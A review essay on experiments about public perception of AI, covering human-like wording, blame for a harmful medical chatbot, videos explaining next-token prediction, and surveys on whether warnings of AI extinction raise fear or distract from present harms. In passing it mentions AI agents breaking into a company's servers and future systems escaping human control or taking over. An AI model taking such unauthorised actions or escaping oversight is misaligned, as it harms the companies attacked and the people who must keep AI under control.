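The researchers invented 16 products and arranged them in eight pairs, such as two drones or two legal advisers. They wrote two pitches of under 80 words for each product, one describing it in human-like terms and one in plain terms. The 954 participants, mostly from South Africa and the UK, saw a human-like pitch for one product in each pair and a plain pitch for the other, assigned at random. Participants then chose the product they would trust more, or the one they thought would work better for its users.

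When people chose for themselves, they picked the product with the human-like pitch in 51% of 4,985 choices, which is not significantly different from half. In the first of two rounds, though, 57% of people preferred the recommendation system with the human-like pitch, while only 43% preferred the drone with one. The drone preference disappeared in the second round, which used a different kind of human-like language. With so many products and comparisons, a few significant results would turn up by chance.

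Forcing people to choose between two products hides some possible effects. If the word "intelligent" made someone trust all AI products a little more, it might raise her opinion of both drones and leave her choice unchanged. Many participants said they distrusted both products and picked the one that would do less damage if it failed. Differences between the products, such as whether a vehicle carried goods or passengers, probably mattered far more to them than the verbs.

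Some people also misunderstood the plain pitches. One participant read about an email assistant that ran on "automatic pattern matching" and said they would trust it with their data more than any AI. The researchers had meant the phrase as a more accurate name for AI, but it led this participant to believe the product was not AI, and their trust depended on that belief.

### Who gets the blame for Dr. A.I.?

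Wording might have more influence on blame. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky about a restaurant fire. People who read that Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" blamed her more, and held her liable for more money, than people who read that "the candle toppled".

The 2025 study applied this idea to AI. In its story, a company called Health A.I. releases a chatbot, Dr. A.I., which recommends a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people end up in hospital and one dies. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The 122 students each read one version, then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

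Average blame barely differed between the two versions. The AI averaged 49.9 in the agent version and 49.1 in the instrument version, and the company averaged 72.1 and 69.3. The researchers found an effect only when they used a statistical model that accounted for students' self-reported experience with AI. In that model, students with little experience blamed the AI more under the agent wording (p = 0.032), and the agent wording also reduced blame on the company.

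The researchers had good reason not to rely on averages, since many students chose exactly 0, 50 or 100. They had also predicted that inexperienced readers would be more susceptible. But the sample was small, and the students rated their experience only after reading the story. The company's average score was also slightly higher in the agent version, although the model estimated a difference in the opposite direction. The instrument version leaves out the statement that Dr. A.I. "made an error", so the two stories don't contain quite the same information.

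*The Effects of Anthropomorphic Linguistic Framing on the Online Sentence Processing* (Petersen) reports a similar pattern from a study that combined ratings with eye-tracking. Describing the AI as an agent led inexperienced readers to blame the AI more and all readers to blame the company less. This adds some support, but a large replication would be much stronger evidence.

### Machine-like wording in Germany

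*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments, run in August 2025, that varied content as well as wording. In the first, 862 Germans read a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version emphasised progress and another risk. Each version had three variants, which presented the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither.

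The researchers measured trust on a seven-point scale. This table compares each version with the risk article that had neither kind of description. The values are calculated from the researchers' published coefficients for a reader with average knowledge and experience of AI.

| Article | Neither description | Human-like | Machine-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0 | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Progress | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

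Machine-like wording raised trust by about half a point in the risk article but not at all in the progress article. Five of the six versions produced similar levels of trust, and the risk article with no description of the chatbot's character produced less. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that either kind of description reassures people who have just read about risks, while people who have read about progress don't need reassurance.

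The descriptions were also favorable. Telling readers that a medical chatbot is precise and objective gives them a reason to trust it, which replacing "thinks" with "processes" would not. The effect in this experiment therefore comes at least partly from the content of the descriptions.

In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages and then chatted with a bot about brain–computer interfaces. The bot was either Kai, which had a human face and a warm manner, or InfoBot, which had a picture of a chip and gave terse answers. People felt more of a personal connection with Kai but trusted the two about equally.

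This experiment also measured fear, after people read the article and before they chatted with the bot. Here too, the content of the article changed how afraid people were. Those who read the progress article were less afraid than those who read the risk article, and people who were less afraid tended to trust the bot slightly more.

The two experiments differed in topic and source material as well as format, and the second had no neutral bot for comparison. They therefore do not establish that machine-like language works in articles and human-like language works in conversation, and the researchers warn against attributing the difference in results to format alone.

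### Why the results differ

These teams' results disagree partly because they measured different things. Trusting a chatbot's medical answers, blaming it for a death and expecting AI to escape human control are separate judgements, and wording could affect one without affecting the others. Only Hou and colleagues asked about losing control. None of the teams asked about extinction or what governments should do, so their results provide only indirect evidence about fear of catastrophe and none about policy priorities.

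The amount of reading doesn't explain the pattern. Hou and colleagues gave people several pages of human-like or plain language and found no clear effect, while the Dr. A.I. story, which seemed to affect some readers, is under a hundred words long.

A better explanation is how closely the wording was tied to what people judged. Students read that Dr. A.I. had made an error and then rated its responsibility for that error. The German readers learned that a chatbot was precise and then said whether they trusted it. But Hou and colleagues' participants read general articles about AI and then assigned blame in unrelated scenarios that were worded the same for everyone, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving out the wrong opening hours. We should expect roughly this pattern if wording affects how people picture a particular event but not their general beliefs about AI. A headline about a rogue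 AI could then shift blame away from the company that ran it without making readers more afraid of AI in general.

The clearer effects also came from texts whose wording carried some information, such as "precise", which is a claim about quality, or "made an error", which is a claim about fault. The differences were small or absent where researchers came closest to changing only the language.

Human-like language may still have a slow effect. About 89% of Hou and colleagues' participants had already used a chatbot, and most had presumably read for years about machines that think and learn. Half an hour of plainer language is unlikely to undo that, and more of the usual language adds little in the same time. Researchers could test for a slow effect by giving volunteers a browser extension that rewrites the verbs in every article they read about AI, then asking them after six months whether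 they think anyone will be able to turn these systems off.

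## Experiments that explain what a language model is

Changing a few verbs in an article probably doesn't change most readers' idea of the machine. Explaining how the machine works could have more effect. According to *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), a philosophy paper, it is hard to see why language models would pose an existential threat if all they do is predict the next token. The paper disputes that this is all they do. But an explanation could calm people even if the reasoning behind it is unsound, and experiments can test whether it does.

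### Machines, tools or companions

The most relevant experiment took place in November 2024. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three videos or no video. They used Prolific to find people who had no background in computing and who rated their own knowledge of AI as basic or very limited. (The published group sizes, of 116 to 118 people, add up to 467, so at least one of them must be slightly wrong.)

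The three videos, each under five minutes long, presented language models as machines, tools or companions, following Dennett's three stances. All had the same narrator, a similar opening and ending, and a passage on how models learn from huge amounts of text.

In the machine video, the narrator says that language models "simply predict what word comes next". In the example "My favorite summer activity is going to the", clues such as "summer" make some words likely, and the model picks one of them, such as "beach" or "mountains". The tool video covers what the models are good for and how to word a request. The companion video compares talking to a model with talking to a close friend who truly cares, and calls language models "social and intelligent beings". It also shows the model as a robot, while the other two videos show it as a box.

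Everyone then rated current language models on 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). The researchers statistically sorted the capacities into three groups, based on which ones people tended to rate alike.

| Capacities | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering and reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as holding beliefs and having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
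| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the ratings, and the increase remained when the researchers excluded five capacities that the video mentioned. Viewers apparently inferred more about the models' minds than the narrator told them.

The machine video did not lower the ratings. The emotional and physiological ratings had little room to fall, since people who saw no video already put them near the bottom of the scale. But the cognitive ratings were around the middle and could have fallen a lot. After hearing that a language model simply predicts words, people still believed about as strongly as before that it knows and remembers things.

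### Did the explanation make people feel better about AI?

Chen and colleagues also asked people how they felt about language models overall, from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive). Those who watched the machine video averaged 4.98, and those who watched no video averaged 4.48. Based on a rough calculation from the published intervals, the true difference could be from about 0.15 to 0.85 points.

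People felt more positive after an explanation of next-word prediction, but the explanation may not be the reason. No group watched a video on a different subject. Any friendly five-minute film about AI might have raised the rating by half a point, and the researchers do not report that the machine video had a larger effect on this question than the other two. The video may also have made people feel more capable, and people tend to like devices they think they can handle. Viewers of the machine and tool videos were more confident than the no-video group that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.15 and 5.39, against 4.70).

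Trust followed a different pattern. It was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31), even though that video described the models most warmly. This is one reason not to treat "attitudes to AI" as a single quantity that a description raises or lowers.

### Answers that contradict themselves

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a follow-up with 604 new participants and the same videos. This time, participants also answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, an invented AI system whose replies the researchers had prepared in advance. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half, including some of the correct ones, contradicted themselves. One reply, for example, begins with the claim that more people have been to the bottom of the Mariana Trench than have walked on the Moon, and ends with the claim that visits to the Moon are more common.

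Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the video they had watched made no significant difference. They were no less likely to agree with Theta when it was wrong, because the researchers had picked questions that few people could answer. Participants did notice contradictions, and across all groups agreement fell from 85% when Theta's reply was consistent to 62% when it was inconsistent. The drop was larger among those who had watched the machine video, from 87% to 57%.

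Chen and colleagues think that presenting language models as machines may make people more vigilant. This is plausible, since someone who has just learned that a model picks from a list of likely words has reason to check whether its sentences contradict each other. But more vigilant readers were not necessarily more accurate in this test, because half of the contradictory replies began with the right answer, and a suspicious reader could reject those too. The extra drop was also one result among many, so it needs to be replicated.

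Nine months after the first experiment, the companion video again led people to attribute more of a mind to language models, this time measured with a shorter list of ten capacities. Using Theta partly reversed this effect. Companion viewers who rated the models' cognitive capacities before answering questions with Theta gave an average of 5.83, while those who rated them afterwards gave 5.41. Answering a few questions with an unreliable system may teach people about its limits better than a video does, though most people would find a real chatbot much more reliable than Theta.

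### Liking AI and expecting a takeover

None of these results measures fear of takeover. Someone might enjoy talking to a chatbot every evening, rate it 1 out of 7 for having feelings, and still think there is a one-in-five chance that its successors will escape human control. Another person might find chatbots unpleasant but consider talk of extinction absurd, and would appear more alarmed than the first in a survey of general feelings about AI.

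How much mind participants attributed to AI looks like a better substitute, because the argument for takeover requires systems with goals, and "having intentions" was one of the 40 capacities on the list. But many of the items were about emotions or bodies, which the argument doesn't require. The argument is also about future systems, while participants were rating current ones, so someone convinced that today's models only predict words could reasonably be as afraid as before of the machines of 2035.

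The results still suggest what a test of fear might find. If learning about next-word prediction doesn't change people's minds about whether a model can reason, it probably wouldn't greatly change their minds about whether a later model could take over. People's feelings changed more easily than their beliefs, so an explanation might reduce worry without changing how likely they think a takeover is.

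### Telling people what a chatbot wants

A more direct approach is to tell people about a system's motives. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes an experiment in which Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues asked 310 people to talk to a mental health support chatbot for about half an hour. They told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about users' well-being, and a third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows hand-written rules.

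People believed some of these descriptions much more readily than others. Of those told that the chatbot cared, 88% believed it, as did 79% of those told that it had no motives, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative. Liu suggests that a warning makes people suspicious in general, so they form their own opinion instead of adopting the one they were given. Another likely reason is that the participants had just spent half an hour with a chatbot that did nothing obviously malicious.

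The descriptions also changed the conversations. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more warmly, which made its replies warmer, and the effect grew as the conversation went on. The opposite happened when people thought the chatbot was manipulative. These effects were stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA. Believing a description of an AI system can therefore make the description look truer, at least if the system adapts to how people treat it.

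People told that the chatbot cared rated its mental health advice higher, though the chatbots were the same in every group. This difference between randomly assigned groups is firmer evidence than comparisons among people who believed their descriptions. Those comparisons lose the benefit of random assignment, because believers may have differed from nonbelievers to begin with, for example by being more trusting.

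"It has no motives" is close to the deflationary description, and about four in five people accepted it after being told once. The experiment didn't test whether they then worried less about AI in general, but it suggests that people easily believe a reassuring account of a chatbot while the chatbot is behaving well. That account was correct for ELIZA, but half an hour of pleasant conversation is poor evidence of whether it is correct for a modern system that runs in a loop with access to tools.

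### Is mistrust a failure to understand?

People who explain AI to calm the public often assume that fear comes from ignorance. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) provides some evidence on this assumption. In March and April 2024, 1,491 members of a nationally representative American panel read three short news excerpts, one each about language, medicine and dating. Half read about advances in AI, with excerpts on GPT-4 and its predecessor, on an algorithm for detecting cervical cancer, and on chatbots such as Replika that act as romantic partners. The other half read about how babies learn language from rhythm, a new type of treatment for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of love.

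After each excerpt, people rated how much they trusted the advance, whether it could benefit humanity, how well they understood it, and whether reading about it made them afraid or excited. They trusted the AI advances less in all three areas, by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for dating.

Nikolova and Angrisani then estimated how much of each gap in trust each of the other ratings accounted for. For each rating, they multiplied the AI text's effect on that rating by the change in trust associated with each extra point. For example, if an AI text raised fear by half a point, and each extra point of fear went with 0.2 points less trust, fear would account for 0.1 points of the gap. The percentages below are calculated from their published estimates.

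| | Language | Medicine | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 16% | 7% | 10% |
| Less excitement | 13% | 48% | 16% |
| Less perceived benefit | 10% | 33% | 27% |
| Less understanding | 7% | 1% | 10% |
| Not explained by these | 54% | 10% | 36% |

When people read about language models, fear accounted for more of the gap than any of the other three channels, but still only about a sixth. Understanding never accounted for more than a tenth, much less than we would expect if people mistrusted AI mainly because they didn't understand it. The gap also didn't depend on how much people said they already knew about AI or science.

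The estimates rest on some strong assumptions. The researchers randomised which text people read, but not how they felt, so distrust of an advance may have caused fear rather than the reverse. The calculation also assumes that the four channels don't affect each other. If not understanding GPT-4 made people afraid of it, some of the effect of poor understanding would be counted as an effect of fear. Understanding was also self-reported, and people may have said they understood after reading one paragraph.

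The texts also differed in more than whether they mentioned AI. For example, trusting a chatbot that acts as a girlfriend is different from trusting a finding about brain chemistry. The gap was smallest in medicine, where the comparison is fairest because both groups read about a way of dealing with cancer.

In Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, Nikolova and Angrisani suggest that low trust could feed fears of losing human control, which could lead to hasty or overly strict regulation. They also suggest that better communication might narrow the gap between perceived and actual risks. They didn't measure fear of losing control or support for regulation. Judging by their data, communicators would probably gain more trust by showing people what an AI system is good for than by explaining how it works.

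### AI literacy

Courses in AI literacy last longer than a video or a paragraph, so they might have larger effects. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) quotes a common definition of AI literacy as the skills needed to evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool. Early courses for schoolchildren taught basic computational thinking and what AI can do. Researchers now put more weight on limits and risks, partly to prevent automation bias, the habit of accepting an automated system's output without question. The risk here is that a student believes a wrong answer, and a course could prevent that without changing her opinion about human extinction.

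*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, offers limited evidence that knowledge, at least of AI safety concepts, does not necessarily reassure people. Among experts less familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems too capable for people to check directly, 41% agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 15% of those familiar with the term. Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were also somewhat less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

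This comparison can't show that learning the terms caused the concern, because experts who already worry about catastrophe are more likely to read papers that use them. The survey also measured familiarity with arguments about danger. Most of these experts presumably knew how next-token prediction works, yet they disagreed about catastrophe.

There seems to be no published experiment or course evaluation that explains next-token prediction to the public and then measures fear of an AI catastrophe, though one may well exist in the large literature on education. The lack of evidence is odd, because people often claim that such explanations calm the public, or ought to.

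### How an explanation could mislead

The machine video used by Chen and colleagues accurately describes how a language model produces text, but it leaves out reward training and the fact that programs can carry out the commands a model writes. A viewer who knew only what the video told her would be well prepared for a chatbot that invents a fact about the Moon, but badly prepared for the news that hundreds of AI agents had broken into a company's servers. If she felt better about AI after watching, that would be partly because of what the video left out.

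Leaving things out isn't always misleading, since no five-minute video can cover everything, but the word "simply" suggests that nothing important is missing.

An honest explanation could also alarm people, because it has to include how little anyone knows about what happens inside a large model. The language model packets in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* included a magazine feature that makes this clear. It describes researchers who experiment on very large models as if the models were natural phenomena, and who discovered one strange behaviour only because they left a training run going for much longer than intended.

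These readers ended up more worried about losing control of AI than people who read about recommendation systems. A rough calculation from the published p-values puts the difference at about six times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They also became slightly more positive about AI's effect on society. Reading an explanation can apparently improve people's general view of AI without reducing their worry about controlling it, and can even increase that worry.

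It is unclear which part of the text caused the difference. Reading about ChatGPT instead of Netflix may be enough to bring loss of control to mind, with or without the admission of ignorance. Every group also read something, so the comparison can't show whether the packets about language models raised this fear or the ones about recommendation systems lowered it.

### An experiment that would settle it

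A good test would start with a plain account of next-token prediction, about as long as the machine video, that takes no position on whether AI is dangerous. The researchers could then add or leave out each of these passages:

- a deflationary passage, saying that prediction is all there is to the system;
- a passage about reward training and about programs that let a model use tools and act on the results;
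- a passage saying that nobody can yet explain most of what happens inside a large model.

Using every combination gives eight versions. A ninth group would watch an equally friendly video on an unrelated topic, such as how refrigerators work, to measure how much of any change comes from watching a friendly explanation, whatever its subject.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many people in each group:

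n ≈ 15.7 / d²

The half-point difference in feeling after the machine video was about 0.4 standard deviations. Beliefs about catastrophe may well change less than feelings, so it would be sensible to plan for an effect of 0.2, which requires about 390 people per group, or roughly 3,500 in all. Each added passage would appear in half of the eight versions, so nearly 1,600 people would see it and as many would not, which is enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations for any one passage.

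The experiment could measure its main outcome by adapting a question from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Kestin and Soares asked people at a Harvard talk how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, with seven ranges to choose from. The lowest range is "under 5%", so a test on the general public should split it up to detect changes such as one in a thousand to one in a hundred. They also asked people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Half of the participants could answer without that assumption, since some people may be calm only because they expect governments to step in.

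Participants should also say how worried they are, and rate extinction, job losses and other harms separately before choosing the most important one. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether any effect lasts.

These questions would show whether an explanation reassures people, but not whether that reassurance is justified. To test that, the survey also needs some questions with known answers, such as whether AI agents have ever broken into a real company's computers without being told to. If people who saw the deflationary passage became less worried and also more likely to wrongly answer "no", the passage would have reassured them by giving them a false belief. If they became less worried and still answered correctly, critics of the passage would need a different objection.

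## Experiments that warn people of catastrophe

Researchers have studied warnings about AI more directly than explanations of it. Several teams have measured whether a warning of catastrophe makes people more afraid of one, and it usually does, at least for the duration of the survey. How much fear rises depends a lot on the audience and on how researchers ask about it. Critics of such warnings also worry that new fears may displace older, better-founded ones.

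### The distraction hypothesis

Bender, Gebru and their coauthors on the "stochastic parrots" paper replied to the 2023 pause letter with a version of the distraction hypothesis, which holds that talk of existential risk draws concern or policy attention away from AI's present harms. Freire and colleagues cite a similar argument, that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

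Warnings that AI might end the world could draw attention away from its present harms in three ways, any of which could happen without the others. Suppose a letting agency's software wrongly rejects a tenant. A reader who has just seen such a warning might become less concerned about the tenant. An editor might drop the tenant's story to make room for one about extinction. A legislator might hold a hearing on superintelligence instead of one on housing software.

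*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, questions each premise of the hypothesis that talk of extinction from AI distracts from present harms. For example, some critics say this talk feeds hype and investment in AI. To support the hypothesis, they would have to show that the talk caused the investment and that the investment drew effort away from present harms. A simpler explanation, according to the analysis, is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction.

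Survey experiments cannot settle where investment comes from, but they can show what a warning does to the reader.

### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report the main test, a set of three experiments, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans through Prolific in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They preregistered their hypotheses for all three experiments.

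Participants in three groups saw five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group's headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's covered present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's covered benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in the New York Times.

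In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this "capability" question might mix up how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be. In the second experiment, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. The third experiment included all three questions.

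People in the third experiment rated AI as less capable of causing an existential catastrophe than present harms, and they thought a catastrophe less likely. Headlines about catastrophe did not reverse that order. People rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is odd if they were picturing human extinction. Perhaps many people give a high score to anything that sounds serious.

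The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, it rose by 0.31 points. That is about half as much relative to the length of the scale, and the statistical evidence for it is weaker.

The distraction hypothesis predicts that the same headlines will lower ratings of present harms. This table gives the headlines' effect on those ratings. The intervals are rough calculations from the published p-values.

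| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Effect | Rough 95% interval | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 | under 0.005 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
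| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would probably pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

Six of the seven effects are in the opposite direction from what the distraction hypothesis predicts. The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which falls just short of statistical significance after adjustment. The third experiment did not reproduce it. The two estimates differ by more than chance would usually explain, so some difference between the experiments may have affected the results. In the second experiment, for instance, half of the participants were British, and each person rated only one statement about present harms instead of all of them.

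Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence that the headlines distracted people. The intervals from the third experiment support a somewhat stronger claim, that any distraction was small. On every question, a fall of much more than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale would be hard to reconcile with the data.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says respondents are much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. But the three main questions measure perceived risk, not worry.

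In their first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also had people rank the risks. The rankings would have been a harder test of their conclusion, but their published test of the distraction hypothesis uses only the separate ratings.

### Readers, newsrooms and legislatures

Freire and colleagues think the results weigh against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals but do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. Hoes is similarly cautious in the university's statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present ones.

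Newsrooms have limited space, so a story about catastrophe can displace one about present harms. If a newspaper runs one AI story a week and replaces a story about a rejected tenant with one about human extinction, its readers may care as much as ever about such tenants, but they won't hear about this one. To estimate the loss, a researcher would have to compare people who saw the catastrophe headlines with people who saw headlines about present harms. A comparison with people who saw no headlines would leave out what readers would have learned from the missing story.

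Legislators also have limited time, and they respond to lobbyists, party leaders and events as well as to voters. So only the policy record can show whether talk of extinction distracts them.

### Good news and bad news

A headline is a very brief treatment, and an earlier experiment by a team that included Brewer and Wilson used an even briefer one, a single sentence. Some people read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and others read that it could spell the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% in the first group, 55% in the second, and 58% among people who read neither sentence.

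Longer texts seem to have a larger effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* used alarming material in its Doomsday packet partly because an earlier experiment had found that such framing affects how people see AI. In that experiment, run in May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read a one-sentence definition of AI. Two groups then read a mock news article of just over 400 words about either AI's benefits or its risks for health care, jobs, public safety and education.

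The researchers measured each outcome on a seven-point scale. Compared with people who read only the definition, readers of the article about benefits expected AI's effects on daily life to be 0.40 points better, and readers of the article about risks expected them to be 0.80 points worse. The article about risks also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points and reduced their trust in science to solve problems by 0.22 points. The article about benefits did not significantly lower the importance people gave to regulation.

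Bad news had about twice the effect of good news on people's expectations. Part of the difference could come from the particular texts, since the researchers tested only one article of each kind. They also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they could not apply this rule to the group that had no article, so the groups may have differed in patience.

The article on risks mostly covered errors, surveillance, unfeeling robots and children who never learn to write. The experiment shows that a few minutes of bad news can lower people's opinion of AI, but it didn't test how people react to hearing that AI might kill everyone.

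### Arguments, counterarguments and answer boxes

Headlines assert a danger but give little argument for it. Two people wrote up arguments about AI risk for the wiki of AI Impacts, a research group, and wanted to know whether the public would find them convincing. They polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest of which had 500 people. They called the survey small and scrappy, and warned that they had not checked it carefully for errors.

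Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity developed it, would cause humanity to go extinct or become "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

In the first round, 21 people lowered their estimate after reading an argument for AI risk, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it also said the argument was fairly compelling. This confused the pollsters at first, but they then considered that the counterarguments listed under each argument might be the reason. Estimates went up overall in the second and fourth rounds, which left the counterarguments out. This explanation is plausible, but the pollsters compared different rounds instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments or not, and 40 people is a very small sample.

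In the largest poll, which included no counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If those who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, an imbalance this large would still appear about 7% of the time.

The answer format mattered at least as much. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider, and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. People with a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People with buttons gave much lower initial estimates. One of the pollsters suggested that seeing buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers feel more acceptable. Across all formats, the mean estimate of the chance of doom was 24%, well above the median of 11%, because a minority gave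 very high answers.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, perhaps because they agreed with the claim about music. Only two of the real arguments did worse at raising estimates.

The worst-performing argument was the appeal to expert opinion, which campaigners use all the time. One commenter noticed that it gave the experts' estimate as around 5%. A reader who started at 20% and trusted experts would sensibly lower their estimate, so the argument could persuade people and still leave them less afraid.

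The arguments that raised estimates most were about human affairs getting out of control, for example through dangerous tools or the speed of change. Arguments about machines as a second intelligent species, or as capable agents with their own goals, ranked lower, even though the agent and takeover descriptions are supposed to be the frightening ones. With only about 45 people per argument, the order could easily change in a larger poll.

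### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an audience at Harvard a much longer warning. He spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and may understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

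Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after an event, and 89 of the roughly 180 attendees answered both times. Assuming that nobody interferes much with AI companies, their average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate and six lowered it.

| How much they had heard about the topic | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
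|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, although all the groups started with similar ones. Among experts, 20% lowered their estimates, but that was two people. The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, and an hour with Soares may have changed how much some people thought they had known beforehand.

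Participants also said whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Overall agreement, which had almost no room to rise, went from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement went from 73% to 85%.

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the rise in estimates. The ratio compares how well two assumptions fit the data. One is that people who changed their estimates raised them at exactly the observed rate, 29 times in 35, and the other is that they were equally likely to go up or down. Choosing the rate to match the data makes the ratio as large as possible. If every rate is treated as equally plausible beforehand, the ratio falls to about 590 to 1, which is still very strong evidence that estimates rose.

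It is not evidence of why they rose, because there was no control group, such as one that heard an equally good speaker argue that the danger is exaggerated. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about how everyone might die, and half of them are missing from the results. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits and add that people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll.

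Estimates rose at Harvard despite counterarguments, whereas counterarguments may have lowered them in the first informal poll. The obvious difference is that Soares was at Harvard to answer the counterarguments. Researchers could test whether this matters by randomly varying whether the audience hears the replies, and the result would help campaigners choose between an article and a debate.

### Probability, concern and priority

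The audience's average rise of about six points is close to the rise that Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* reports for ordinary survey-takers. The Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, had 500 Americans and Dutch people read an article or watch a video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. As at Harvard, there was no control group.

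In April 2023, Existential Risk Observatory ran a second study with 350 Americans and also asked them to rate their concern from 0 to 10. About 50 people saw each item.

| Article or video | Rise in estimated probability, in points | Rise in concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Time, by Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| The Economist | 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | 8 | 0.7 |
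| Fox News article | 4 | 0.9 |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | 4 | 1.3 |

Every item raised both concern and the estimated probability of catastrophe, but not in proportion. The two Time articles raised concern equally, but Yudkowsky's raised the estimated probability nearly three times as much as the other. The Fox News video raised the estimated probability about as much as The Economist's item did, but raised concern only half as much. Some of these differences must be noise, because each item was tested on so few people. Still, ranking the warnings by concern gives a different order from ranking them by estimated probability.

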